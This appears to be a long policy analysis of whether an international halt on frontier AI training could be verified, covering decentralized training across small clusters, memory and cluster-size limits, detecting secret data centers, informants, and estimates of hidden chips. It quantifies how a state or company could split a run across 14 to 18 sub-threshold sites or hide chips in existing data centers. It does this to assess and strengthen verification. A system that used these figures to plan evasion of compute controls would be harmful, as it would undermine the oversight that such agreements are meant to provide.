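This is reassuring about the frontier but much less reassuring about a halt, because the cap would be 500 times lower than Grok 4's training compute. Covenant-72B used about half as much compute as the Strict Threshold, and at 20-fold growth a year, the next doubling would take less than three months. Sevilla is also describing start-ups and volunteers who have to recruit chip owners, which a government that already has hidden chips would not need to do.

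Big companies may also link their data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run across a dozen sites that would use 10 gigawatts in total. Such a run is little threat to a halt because each site would be visible from satellites.

### How many legal sites would break the cap?

Under MIRI's assumptions, one cluster of 16 H100s performs 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it delivers about 1.23 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching the Strict Threshold in that time would therefore take

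10^24 ÷ (1.23 × 10^23) ≈ 8 sites.

The next table repeats the calculation for other periods and adds the efficiency loss that Sevilla derives from the scaling laws. The last column assumes that governments have cut the limit to eight chips.

| Time allowed | 16-chip sites, no losses | 16-chip sites, with losses | 8-chip sites, with losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 24 | 53 | 125 |
| 90 days | 8 | 14 | 32 |
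| 180 days | 4 | 6 | 14 |

Rahman estimates higher losses, and interpolating between his results gives about 18 sites instead of 14 for 90 days. He estimates that a 16-chip site costs about $800,000 including servers and networking, so the operation would cost between $11 million and $15 million. The draft already forbids such an operation, but an inspector who found one site would see only a cluster of legal size.

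The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models is even easier to break. Eight sites would reach it in nine days if spreading the work out lost no efficiency, and further training loses less efficiency this way than training a new model does. Much of it now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Most of the computation goes into writing the attempts, which sites can do separately, even with weights that are a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way to improve a model with 32 billion weights.

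### Larger runs lose much more

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much training a well-funded developer could do using sites that stay under MIRI's original 16-chip limit and have ordinary internet connections. He allows up to 740 days for training, so his estimates involve fewer sites than a 90-day run would need.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Share of computation that counts | Central training that gives an equal model |
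|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column is lower because a small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. In the bottom row, it trains on about 51 times the efficient amount. Each copy of the model in that row is also split between two sites, which halves the number of copies and so reduces the drift. Rahman's largest run gives a model equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of well-planned training, roughly what GPT-4 took and about a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's total. His results therefore don't support his conclusion that distributed training can produce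 models "as capable as current frontier models".

The 740 days come from a formula for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the growth rates of hardware, software and investment. A longer run would finish behind one that started later with better chips, better methods or more money. At today's growth rates, the formula gives about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a halt would slow hardware progress to 6 percent a year, software to 50 percent and investment to 3 percent, which gives about two years. A halt that succeeds in slowing progress therefore also makes very long secret runs more worthwhile. They are riskier for the people running them, though, because inspectors and informants have more time to expose them.

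His results are much firmer for small networks than for large ones. He fitted the efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, using models of up to 16 billion weights. For the 10^26 run, he extrapolates to more than a hundred times as many copies. He also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text and never needs to repeat any. Breaching the Strict Threshold in 90 days would take 14 to 18 sites, which is close to the number researchers have tested and about as many as Covenant-72B used.

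### Memory limits

Rahman's main proposal is the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes that MIRI has since added to its draft. Under the simplest form of DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model. The original rule counted only computing speed, so an owner could choose older chips with a lot of memory for their speed and fit a model of about 240 billion weights on a legal site. The new limit reduces this to about 91 billion. To train a larger model, a developer would have to split it between sites, which would then need to exchange data much more often.

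The rule places little burden on honest owners, according to Rahman, because ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers fall below its threshold. It mainly affects chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. Under the old rule, an owner could keep 50 A100s with 80 gigabytes each without registering, but the new one allows only 16. For the newer GH200, which can carry 144 gigabytes, the number falls from 16 to eight, and for the H100 it stays at 16.

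MIRI wrote in an April 2026 post that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. A month later, Rahman estimated that it would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by roughly 50 percent and require about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality. The limit makes no difference to a 10^24 FLOP run, because his cheapest plan uses ordinary H100s that already comply with it. So the rule makes larger breaches more expensive but doesn't raise the cost of just crossing the Strict Threshold.

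Better ways of splitting models could weaken it further. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports that the company Macrocosmos divided a model of 100 billion weights into 16 parts, each on a single GPU, and by its own account reached about 65 percent of data center speed. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* puts the total at 48 A100s in five American data centers. This was an early run rather than a finished model. Rahman warns that splitting a model eight ways could waste almost half the computation.

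### Watching the traffic

Barnett suggested that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers. Rahman rates the effectiveness of this as "very low" against both private groups and states, and does not recommend it. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider can see only how much data moves and where it goes. In his simulations, a training run above 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 megabits per second at each site, and a careful operator could make that look like ordinary use. He thinks the problem favors the evader but that more research is needed.

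Slowing everyone's internet would work better. With connections of 10 megabits per second, the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $2.8 billion, about 90 times as much as at 100 megabits. But governments would have to slow household connections to a fraction of their current speeds, a burden Rahman calls extreme.

Network measurements are more useful in data centers that inspectors can already enter. MIRI notes that inspectors who sample a site's normal work can learn which patterns of power use and network activity are harmless. Another check on declared data centers is to use cables too slow for training, but MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* acknowledges that DiLoCo weakens this check.

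### Money, informants and inspections

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work and how much they would burden people who are not training anything in secret:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against a state | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower internet connections | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
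| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

He also recommends checking financial and purchase records. A company that spends $441 million on chips would attract attention, and auditors could look for buyers who split a large order into small ones, as banks look for customers who split up cash deposits. This works for private companies in market economies, but a government can hide the purchase in its own budget. Even a private buyer might break the Strict Threshold unnoticed, because doing so costs a few million dollars, about what a small company might spend on ordinary computing.

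Whistleblower programs have the same limitation. Rahman argues that hundreds or thousands of sites need many technicians, any of whom could report the training. But 14 sites need only a few technicians. He also concedes that a program run by one country cannot easily reach people who work for another government.

A chip registry would force an evader to find more untracked chips, because spreading a training run across many sites wastes computation. Rahman admits that current chips lack the hardware for location checks, and that newer training methods can combine tracked chips with old, unregistered ones. He also supports designing future chips so that they could have fast connections only to an approved group, which he says would block DiLoCo. That seems doubtful, because DiLoCo works over slow connections.

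Inspections of suspected sites have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia carried out 18 a year between 2011 and 2022. Finding one site could lead inspectors to the rest of the network. They would need to visit the suspected sites at the same time, because the others could keep training without the one they had found.

In April, MIRI's post called it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep training across many small sites secret, but it assumed tens of thousands of sites. That many would be very hard to hide, but exceeding 10^24 FLOP takes far fewer. Rahman's paper also rates no measure above "medium" against a state and says that none would defeat a determined state by itself.

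### A lower limit on cluster size

If the memory limit were not enough, Barnett would consider a lower limit on cluster size. With eight chips per site, an evader trying to reach the Strict Threshold in 90 days would need 32 sites instead of 14. The total chip count would rise by less than a fifth, so most of the added difficulty would come from renting, equipping and staffing more sites. Each site would also have half the memory, which would roughly halve the largest model it could hold.

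Barnett concedes that a lower limit would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. Inspectors would have to register many more laboratories and small firms. Most of that burden would fall on owners who obeyed the rule, while someone who ignored it would have smaller sites to hide.

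## How small a secret data center can be and still be found

A site with 100,000 AI chips would be hard to hide, but one with 16 could pass for an office server room. A site becomes too small for physical signs to be much use somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 chips. Below that, inspectors depend mainly on purchase records and on people who know about the site.

### What gives a large site away

Electricity use is the most reliable sign, because transmission lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained analyst looking at a satellite image with 50-centimeter pixels can usually pick out a very large building with a flat, pale roof, along with its substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with big circular fans. A similar building with only trucks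 around it is probably a warehouse. Construction is easier to spot than a finished site because it typically takes 18 to 30 months and changes a large area of ground.

The study's author, who had worked on Epoch AI's satellite project, tried the method on two known sites. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the author found three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two, and the author correctly inferred from the size of the third that it would supply about 150 megawatts.

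Images are much worse for counting chips. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment at Colossus to estimate that the site needed between 200 and 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the difference between Epoch's low and high estimates is enough to power about 250,000 H100s.

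The Federation of American Scientists study also warns that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. The locations of both its test sites were already publicly known. The study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 42,000 to 83,000 H100s, and even these may have buildings too generic to recognize as data centers. Smaller centers can fit inside existing buildings. Intelligence agencies presumably have better images, and newer commercial satellites can measure heat. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can measure the heat of individual buildings. But the published evidence is much stronger for checking a suspected site than for searching a whole country.

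### A data center inside a mountain

A government could avoid transmission lines by generating power on site. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* considers the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker whose diesel generators could probably run about 10,000 advanced AI chips. The paper estimates that those chips would need about one tank truck of diesel a day, and that 200,000 chips would need 20 trucks a day.

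To check this, assume that each chip needs 1.2 kilowatts, that a generator gets 4 kilowatt-hours from a liter of diesel, and that a truck carries 34,000 liters (about 9,000 US gallons). Then 10,000 chips need

10,000 × 1.2 × 24 = 288,000 kilowatt-hours a day,

which takes

288,000 ÷ 4 = 72,000 liters, or about 2.1 truckloads.

By the same calculation, 200,000 chips need about 42 truckloads a day. These figures are twice MIRI's. Counting only the H100's rated power of 700 watts gives 1.2 truckloads a day for 10,000 chips, so MIRI may have left out the power used by the rest of the server. Forty trucks a day would stand out almost anywhere, but two might look like normal deliveries to a large military base.

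Some governments could power a secret data center with a naval reactor. The US Navy has at least 100 nuclear reactors, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and each produces tens of megawatts of electricity or more. A 50-megawatt reactor could power about 42,000 H100s. Governments have experience watching for new nuclear plants, but that experience would help less if a navy diverted a reactor it already had.

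### From 10,000 chips down to 16

The next table extends the calculation to smaller clusters. It uses the same assumptions about power and diesel, and MIRI's assumptions about computing speed. The last column is a judgment about which signals would remain.

| H100s | Power | Comparable to | Diesel, if off the grid | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Signals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 240 MW | 220,000 American homes | 42 trucks a day | 1.4 hours | Power, heat, cooling, construction, purchases, many staff |
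| 10,000 | 12 MW | 11,000 American homes | 2 trucks a day | 1.2 days | Power and cooling, unless the site is already a data center; purchases, staff |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 8 roadside fast chargers for electric cars | 1 truck every 5 days | 12 days | Purchases, technicians |
| 100 | 120 kW | 1 fast charger | 1 truck every 7 weeks | 117 days | Purchases, a few staff |
| 16 | 19 kW | 2 home car chargers | 1 truck every 10 months | 730 days | Purchases, one or two people |

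*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that even the 6 megawatts needed for 5,000 H100s is probably too little to reveal a secret site. Around 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and in 2024 more than 80 percent of data center electricity was used for work other than AI. A covert project could put its chips in one of these centers, where the power supply and cooling already have an innocent explanation. Some of the newest chips need liquid cooling, which might look unusual, but H100s can be air-cooled.

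Small training runs also use little energy in total. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 337 megawatt-hours on H100s, whether on 16 chips or 10,000, because a smaller cluster runs for longer. About 35 American homes use that much electricity in a year. Generating it would take two and a half truckloads of diesel, which an operator could store before starting. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 1,240 truckloads. Energy use can therefore help reveal a run that large, but it is almost useless for finding one that only just exceeds MIRI's Strict Threshold.

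The signal is also getting weaker, because chips' computing speed per watt has been rising about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for five years, the same computation would take about a tenth of the power. A halt that stopped chip development would end this trend, but a covert project could still use the most efficient chips made before the halt.

Data from power companies could help find medium-sized sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), suggest checking a country's list of declared data centers against data on its power grid. Governments treat details of their grids as sensitive, so the team proposes that a secure computer compare the country's data with a rival's estimates without showing either side the other's figures. They admit that a rival might design its questions to extract secrets. The comparison also would not pick out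 a load as small as one fast car charger.

### Records and people

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give people a larger role than satellites. They propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm that a state was obeying the rules:

| Layer | How it works |
|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they compute |
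| Network taps | Separate devices copy samples of the data passing between chips |
| Physical sensors | Meters check whether power use and other measurements match the declared work |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely and may receive rewards |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted communications and hacking |

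They treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites as supplements because a determined state could evade them. Their scheme covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they don't claim it would find clusters of 16 or 100 chips.

The three hardware layers need years of further work, and they would do little to find chips already hidden. Baker and colleagues would counter secret sites by using chips or servers that cannot run without authorization, and by tracking chips from the factory onward. A chip sold before the halt has no such lock. Inspectors might reconstruct its history from sales records, but if they couldn't, only the three layers that depend on people would be left.

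Those layers work best against large teams. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. Suppose each person on a secret project independently has a 1 percent chance per year of exposing it. The chance of exposure within a year is then 95 percent for a team of 300, 26 percent for a team of 30 and 5 percent for a team of five. A government could lower these odds by choosing loyal people and keeping them under surveillance.

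Some ways of hiding a data center from satellites increase the number of people who could reveal it. An underwater data center would be invisible from above, but few companies have experience building one, and their employees might talk. A state that put 1,000 chips in an ordinary commercial building would not need their help.

### Finding a site and proving that none exists

Although finding one secret data center is enough to show that a state has cheated, a search that finds none does not show that the state has complied. As Harack and colleagues point out, a state can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but it has no equally simple way to prove it lacks them.

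How much an unsuccessful search reassures a rival depends on how likely it was to succeed. If the rival first thinks there is a probability p that a secret site exists, and a search would find such a site with probability d, then after a search that finds nothing the probability is

p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d).

Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a secret site exists. If a search would have a 90 percent chance of finding it, which might be reasonable for a site with 100,000 chips, an unsuccessful search lowers the rival's suspicion to 4 percent. If the chance of finding it is 10 percent, as it might be for a site with 100 chips, suspicion only falls to 28 percent. Even a perfectly conducted inspection could therefore leave the rival almost as worried about small sites as before.

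Sales records can reassure a rival by putting an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. But if the records list 2 million H100s and inspectors find 99 percent of them, 20,000 are still missing.

A refusal to allow inspections is also ambiguous. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. They conclude that satellites and spying are not enough to verify rules on AI without the inspected state's cooperation.

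Governments have accepted arms treaties without being certain they could catch every violation. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz testified that absolute verification was impossible, but that the successive layers of checks in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles were good enough. Both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have mattered little. A halt on AI might need stricter verification, because a few thousand hidden chips could defeat its purpose if they were enough to train a dangerous model.

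### MIRI's reply to the charge that states would cheat

Critics of the draft agreement say a country such as China would sign it and then start a covert project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies that such a project would have to escape many checks at once, including supplier audits, satellite images, power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers. It would also need skilled researchers. The reply's author guesses that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on them. Inspectors could plausibly track 500 people.

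The author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape. If they were all in one place, 10,000 would take about 19 months to match Grok 4's training run, and 500,000 would take 12 days. The author expects the number to fall as chips break and inspectors find more of them, and thinks it can probably be kept low enough not to be a major concern. At the upper end of the range, that would be true only if the chips were scattered among many owners.

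The reply also relies on deterrence. Controls on chips and research make a secret project less likely to succeed, and the threat of punishment, from sanctions up to the destruction of data centers, makes it riskier to attempt. The author expects leaders who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to demand whatever access they need, and calls this "verification at gunpoint". This depends heavily on what leaders believe, because a government that saw superintelligence as a way to defeat its rivals would have more reason to cheat and might accept a larger risk of punishment.

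One commenter doubted that the plan would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which might buy chips that had no legal use and recruit researchers who opposed the ban. A MIRI researcher answered that most chips would still have legal uses, such as running existing models, so there would be no large surplus. Governments would also try to keep chips and experts away from cartels, as they try to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists.

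Even good inspections would not show how far an undetected project had progressed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute discusses running a supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as a covert project might have, to try to find out what the covert project could achieve. The author has mixed feelings about this idea because the shadow project might itself build something dangerous.

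### How far weak signals add up

If several methods work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a project is

D = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn),

where each p is one method's chance of success. Suppose there are five methods (purchase records, power data, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence) and each has a 10 percent chance per year. The combined chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent in the first year. After five years it reaches 93 percent. On these assumptions, MIRI is right that weak signals can add up to a strong one.

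But the same precautions can defeat several methods at once. A small, loyal team gives whistleblower programs, interviews and foreign spies less to work with, and a government that runs the project can falsify both purchase and power records. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless, so that each method has an 18 percent chance per year of finding them, and half are careful, so that each has only a 2 percent chance. Each method still averages 10 percent, but the combined chances are lower:

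| Time | Independent methods | Half careless, half careful | Careful projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41% | 36% | 10% |
| 2 years | 65% | 52% | 18% |
| 5 years | 93% | 69% | 40% |
| 10 years | 99% | 82% | 64% |

These chances are invented, but the pattern would hold for other numbers. Inspectors catch the careless projects early, so about 99 percent of the projects that survive five years are careful. A competent government would try to be careful from the start, so the last column is probably the best guide to the projects that matter most. Adding a sixth method helps only a little if it fails for the same reasons as the other five, but it would help more if it relied on something else, such as sales records kept in another country.

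The run may also finish before anyone finds it. If 1,000 H100s have a 41 percent chance of being discovered per year, they have less than a 2 percent chance of being discovered in the 12 days they need to reach the Strict Threshold. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding the chips while the project was buying and installing them. By comparison, a careful project that ran 16 chips for two years would have an 18 percent chance of being discovered.

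Deterrence depends on the same figures. For a government that weighs only expected gains and losses, cheating is worthwhile unless

penalty > gain × (1 − D) ÷ D,

where D is the chance of discovery before the project succeeds. If D is 65 percent, a penalty about half as large as the gain is enough. If D is 18 percent, the penalty has to be about four and a half times the gain. Threats can therefore make up for weak detection only if the government believes that its rivals would carry them out.

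## The AI Futures Project's estimates for secret programs and a shutdown

A government planning a secret AI project would probably start hiding chips before an agreement took effect. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, has estimated how many chips China could hide this way and how long it would need to build a superintelligence with them. The estimates appear in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends slowing AI development and compares this with a complete shutdown.

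### Slowing down or stopping

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the main proposal, Plan A, as delaying superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the United States and China don't make a deal. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but says the opinions in his essay are his own, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers that both sides could audit. Companies would keep training stronger models there, under a capability limit that the governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI as good as the best human experts and use it to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

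Companies would also have to publish their training methods, though not their weights. The AI Futures Project expects companies to spend less on finding new methods if competitors can use those methods immediately. It wants AI to improve mainly through more computing power, because a covert project can copy a published method but not a data center.

Plan S, the shutdown, is closer to MIRI's draft agreement. It would stop frontier training and research on better methods worldwide by 2030, while existing models kept running. American and Chinese auditors would work inside each other's AI projects. The AI Futures Project expects Plan S to slow progress at least tenfold. In a discussion with readers, it said the plan was a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

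### How many chips China could hide

The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States enforces Plan A competently. The team thinks that by the time the deal begins, China could have between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating.

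The number of hidden chips is this share multiplied by the world's stock. The AI Futures Project assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The reported median is about 1.5 million, or 0.75 percent of that stock. In the scenario, the full system of controls isn't ready until 2030, when the stock would be larger and 1.5 million would be a smaller share of it.

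China could collect these chips from old stock with poor records, from smugglers or from new production. New production would be the largest of these sources. If the world's stock grows at a steady percentage rate from 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026 to 200 million at the start of 2029, manufacturers add about 113 million in the final year. Diverting 1.5 million would take 1.3 percent of that.

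Hiding the chips would be harder than buying them. A single site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be as large as Colossus 2 and, with the same equipment, would draw about 1.3 gigawatts. If chips keep becoming 1.6 times as efficient each year, a site with the same computing power would still draw more than 400 megawatts in 2029, far too much to pass for an ordinary building.

China would therefore have to divide the chips among many sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify international AI agreements, says a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide but cannot be ruled out. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000. China would need 150 sites of that size. Training one model across all of them would take about 2.7 times as much computation as training it in a single data center, if the efficiency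 losses matched Sevilla's estimate for decentralized training.

The 1.5 million figure is for the start of the deal and doesn't account for later detection. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would very likely find a smaller project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents. By 2040 in the scenario, the governments are very confident that no covert project exists, partly because AI has helped invent reliable lie detectors. According to one reply to readers, such lie detectors have a two-thirds chance of being invented if AI development pauses at the level of top experts, and little in the case for Plan A depends on them. Without them, though, the governments would have less reason for their confidence in 2040 and would have to rely more on inspections and spying.

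The team's members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they still consider the estimates very uncertain.

### Can governments trace 98.5 percent of the chips?

Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the team expects governments to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly by finding the large data centers and following customer records. The remaining 1.5 percent is slightly more than the top of the range for a Chinese diversion. The two estimates are compatible because the 1.5 percent includes every chip that inspectors fail to find, such as broken ones and those with small owners around the world, whereas the diversion includes only chips that one government has collected. Alexander assumes the worst case, in which China has hidden the entire 1.5 percent.

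He also says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were in audited data centers. That does not follow, because China has only a small part of the world's chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world total, including chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. If China had an eighth of 200 million, it would have 25 million. Hiding 1.5 million of those would conceal 6 percent, so American auditors would see 94 percent. Today, hiding 1.5 million would take more than half of the computing power available to China, so the figure makes sense only for the much larger stock of 2029.

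Other evidence suggests that tracing would be less complete. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents produced so far, or 78 percent, can be traced to the company that owns them. It estimates that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving on the order of a million untraced. That would be about 5 percent of the stock, more than three times the share Alexander reports. The untraced chips include some that nobody is hiding, and governments could use private sales records that outside researchers lack. Still, the paper gives a million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and a cluster of that size could match Grok 4's training run in about six days.

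The smuggling record also makes the 0.1 to 1.4 percent range look optimistic. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China make up about 3 percent of the world's stock, more than twice the top of the range. China might declare many of those chips, but they got past American enforcement, and the team's estimate depends on that enforcement becoming competent.

The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, is similarly optimistic about where the chips are. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of his July interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) about the plan, gives his view that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. He estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Alexander thinks the hardware could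 be ready in one to two years, sooner than Scher and colleagues assumed.

### What the hidden chips could do

At the speed MIRI assumes, 1.5 million H100s would reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 11 minutes and match Grok 4's training run in four days. MIRI's design relies on small clusters being slow, and that slowness would not hinder a project of this size.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects a covert project to take a long time, because building a superintelligence would require years of experiments as well as a large training run. One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. A reader pointed out that this project seems to match top human experts only in 2043 and to reach superintelligence in about 2044. If the deal had not stopped them, companies in an open race would have needed only about another year. The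 reader asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do the same work.

The team answered that progress depends heavily on computing power. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research and development, so the covert project has 1/200 as much computing power for research as the rest of the world.

As a rough check, the forecasters' formula for research speed can be applied to a project with 200 times less compute and equally good researchers. If research speed grows with the square root of compute (an exponent of 0.5), the project works about 14 times more slowly. It would need about 14 years, from 2030 to 2044, to do a year of open research. If AI systems do all the research, the exponent rises to about 0.75 and the delay is much longer. The table applies both exponents to the team's range.

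| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Time to match Grok 4 | Time for one year of open research, human researchers | Same, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 29 days | 22 years | 106 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 12 days | 14 years | 53 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 3.9 days | 8 years | 23 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 2.1 days | 6 years | 15 years |

The agreement on 2044 may be a coincidence, since the team's model is more detailed, and the longest delays are the least reliable. But the table shows that the delay depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. At the median of 1.5 million, human researchers would need eight years instead of 14. Alexander says a project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would take "somewhere north of a decade". With that share, the formula gives about six years for human researchers and 14 for AI systems, so his figure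 is plausible only if AI does much of the work.

The comparison also treats the rest of the world as one research program. In an open race, several companies would divide the 100 million H100-equivalents and repeat much of each other's work. A company with a fifth of them would have only 40 times as much compute as the smaller covert project, so the project would be about six times slower.

Published methods would speed up the covert project further. Another reader doubted that limiting new methods in declared data centers would be enough, because if a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, 1.5 million H100s perform at least as many as 1.5 million brains. A project that discovered how to make AI learn as efficiently as a person would have plenty of computing power. One author replied that Plan A restricts methods more than chips because methods can spread in this way. The reader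 also asked what would stop the project from making the forbidden discoveries itself. Plan A can slow those discoveries by limiting the project's chips, but it cannot prevent them.

### Each year of delay adds hidden chips

The same percentage of hidden chips becomes more dangerous as the world's stock of chips grows. That stock would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year from March 2026 to reach 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, slightly less than Epoch AI's recent figure for growth in chip sales. The next table assumes this growth and applies the team's range to earlier dates.

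| Start of the agreement | World stock | Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 20 million | 20,000 to 280,000 | 9.5 months to 21 days |
| January 2027 | 38 million | 38,000 to 530,000 | 5 months to 11 days |
| January 2028 | 87 million | 87,000 to 1.2 million | 67 to 5 days |
| January 2029 | 200 million | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 29 to 2 days |

Inspectors would have to cut the hidden share by more than half each year just to keep the number of hidden chips constant. They might get better at tracing chips, but a government that expected a deal would also have longer to prepare.

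Delaying a deal makes covert projects more dangerous because methods improve in the meantime. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can do all of a company's programming. One author thinks the danger from covert projects looks manageable at that point and would be smaller if the deal began earlier. If it began after AI had automated programming, a covert project would start with much better tools and would be far more worrying. The author also expects political support to grow as AI affects people more, so the best time to start may come before enough governments are willing.

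### How long would a shutdown last?

The AI Futures Project's main argument against Plan S is that the shutdown deal "will probably break down eventually". According to secondhand summaries, the group considers a collapse within a decade plausible, but the line that readers quote from Plan S gives no date. The estimate is therefore best read as a judgment that a shutdown would be temporary and might last ten years.

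Astral Codex Ten supports a similar timescale with two arms-control examples. The nuclear treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Durations ranging from two years to more than 30 do little to show whether an AI deal would last one decade or several. Alexander thinks the governments should achieve what they want from the deal within a decade or two. He adds that hidden chips and better training methods make waiting more dangerous.

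If Plan S collapsed, the world would return to the race with AI not much better than before. The AI Futures Project argues that Plan A would achieve more in the same number of years, since people would have used increasingly capable AI for safety research. That benefit depends on inspectors and developers keeping the more capable AI under control in the meantime.

One reader proposed making a collapse of the deal less dangerous by having governments destroy many existing chips, the chip factories, the machines that print the circuits and the equipment for building those machines. The reader estimates that rebuilding the supply chain and training leading models again would then take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to negotiate a new deal. Another reader supported the estimate by noting that China has spent years trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet machine. In 2025,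 Reuters reported that China had a prototype and was aiming for working chips by 2028. That suggests the work can take close to a decade even with former ASML employees and strong state support.

The team called this a variant of Plan S that was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A". Plan S as written is less strict. A critic on the same forum objected to letting chip factories expand and chip research continue, because several more decades of cheaper and faster chips would make the race much quicker when the shutdown ended. The critic would cut production and ban research into more efficient chips. Hidden chips might then become rarer as owners sold them to the government, staff changed and intelligence agencies accumulated evidence. Even a failed shutdown could then leave the world with fewer chips than at the start.

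### When everyone else has stopped

The AI Futures Project worries that even if the industry were dismantled, enough chips would remain for a dangerous covert project. In its example, a project with 100,000 hidden GPUs continues research for ten years after everyone else has stopped. By 2040 it has improved its methods 10- to 100-fold and is a few years from automating AI research. Superintelligence might follow a few years after that. In Plan A, the same number of chips would give a country little advantage, because everyone would have access to far better AI from the declared data centers.

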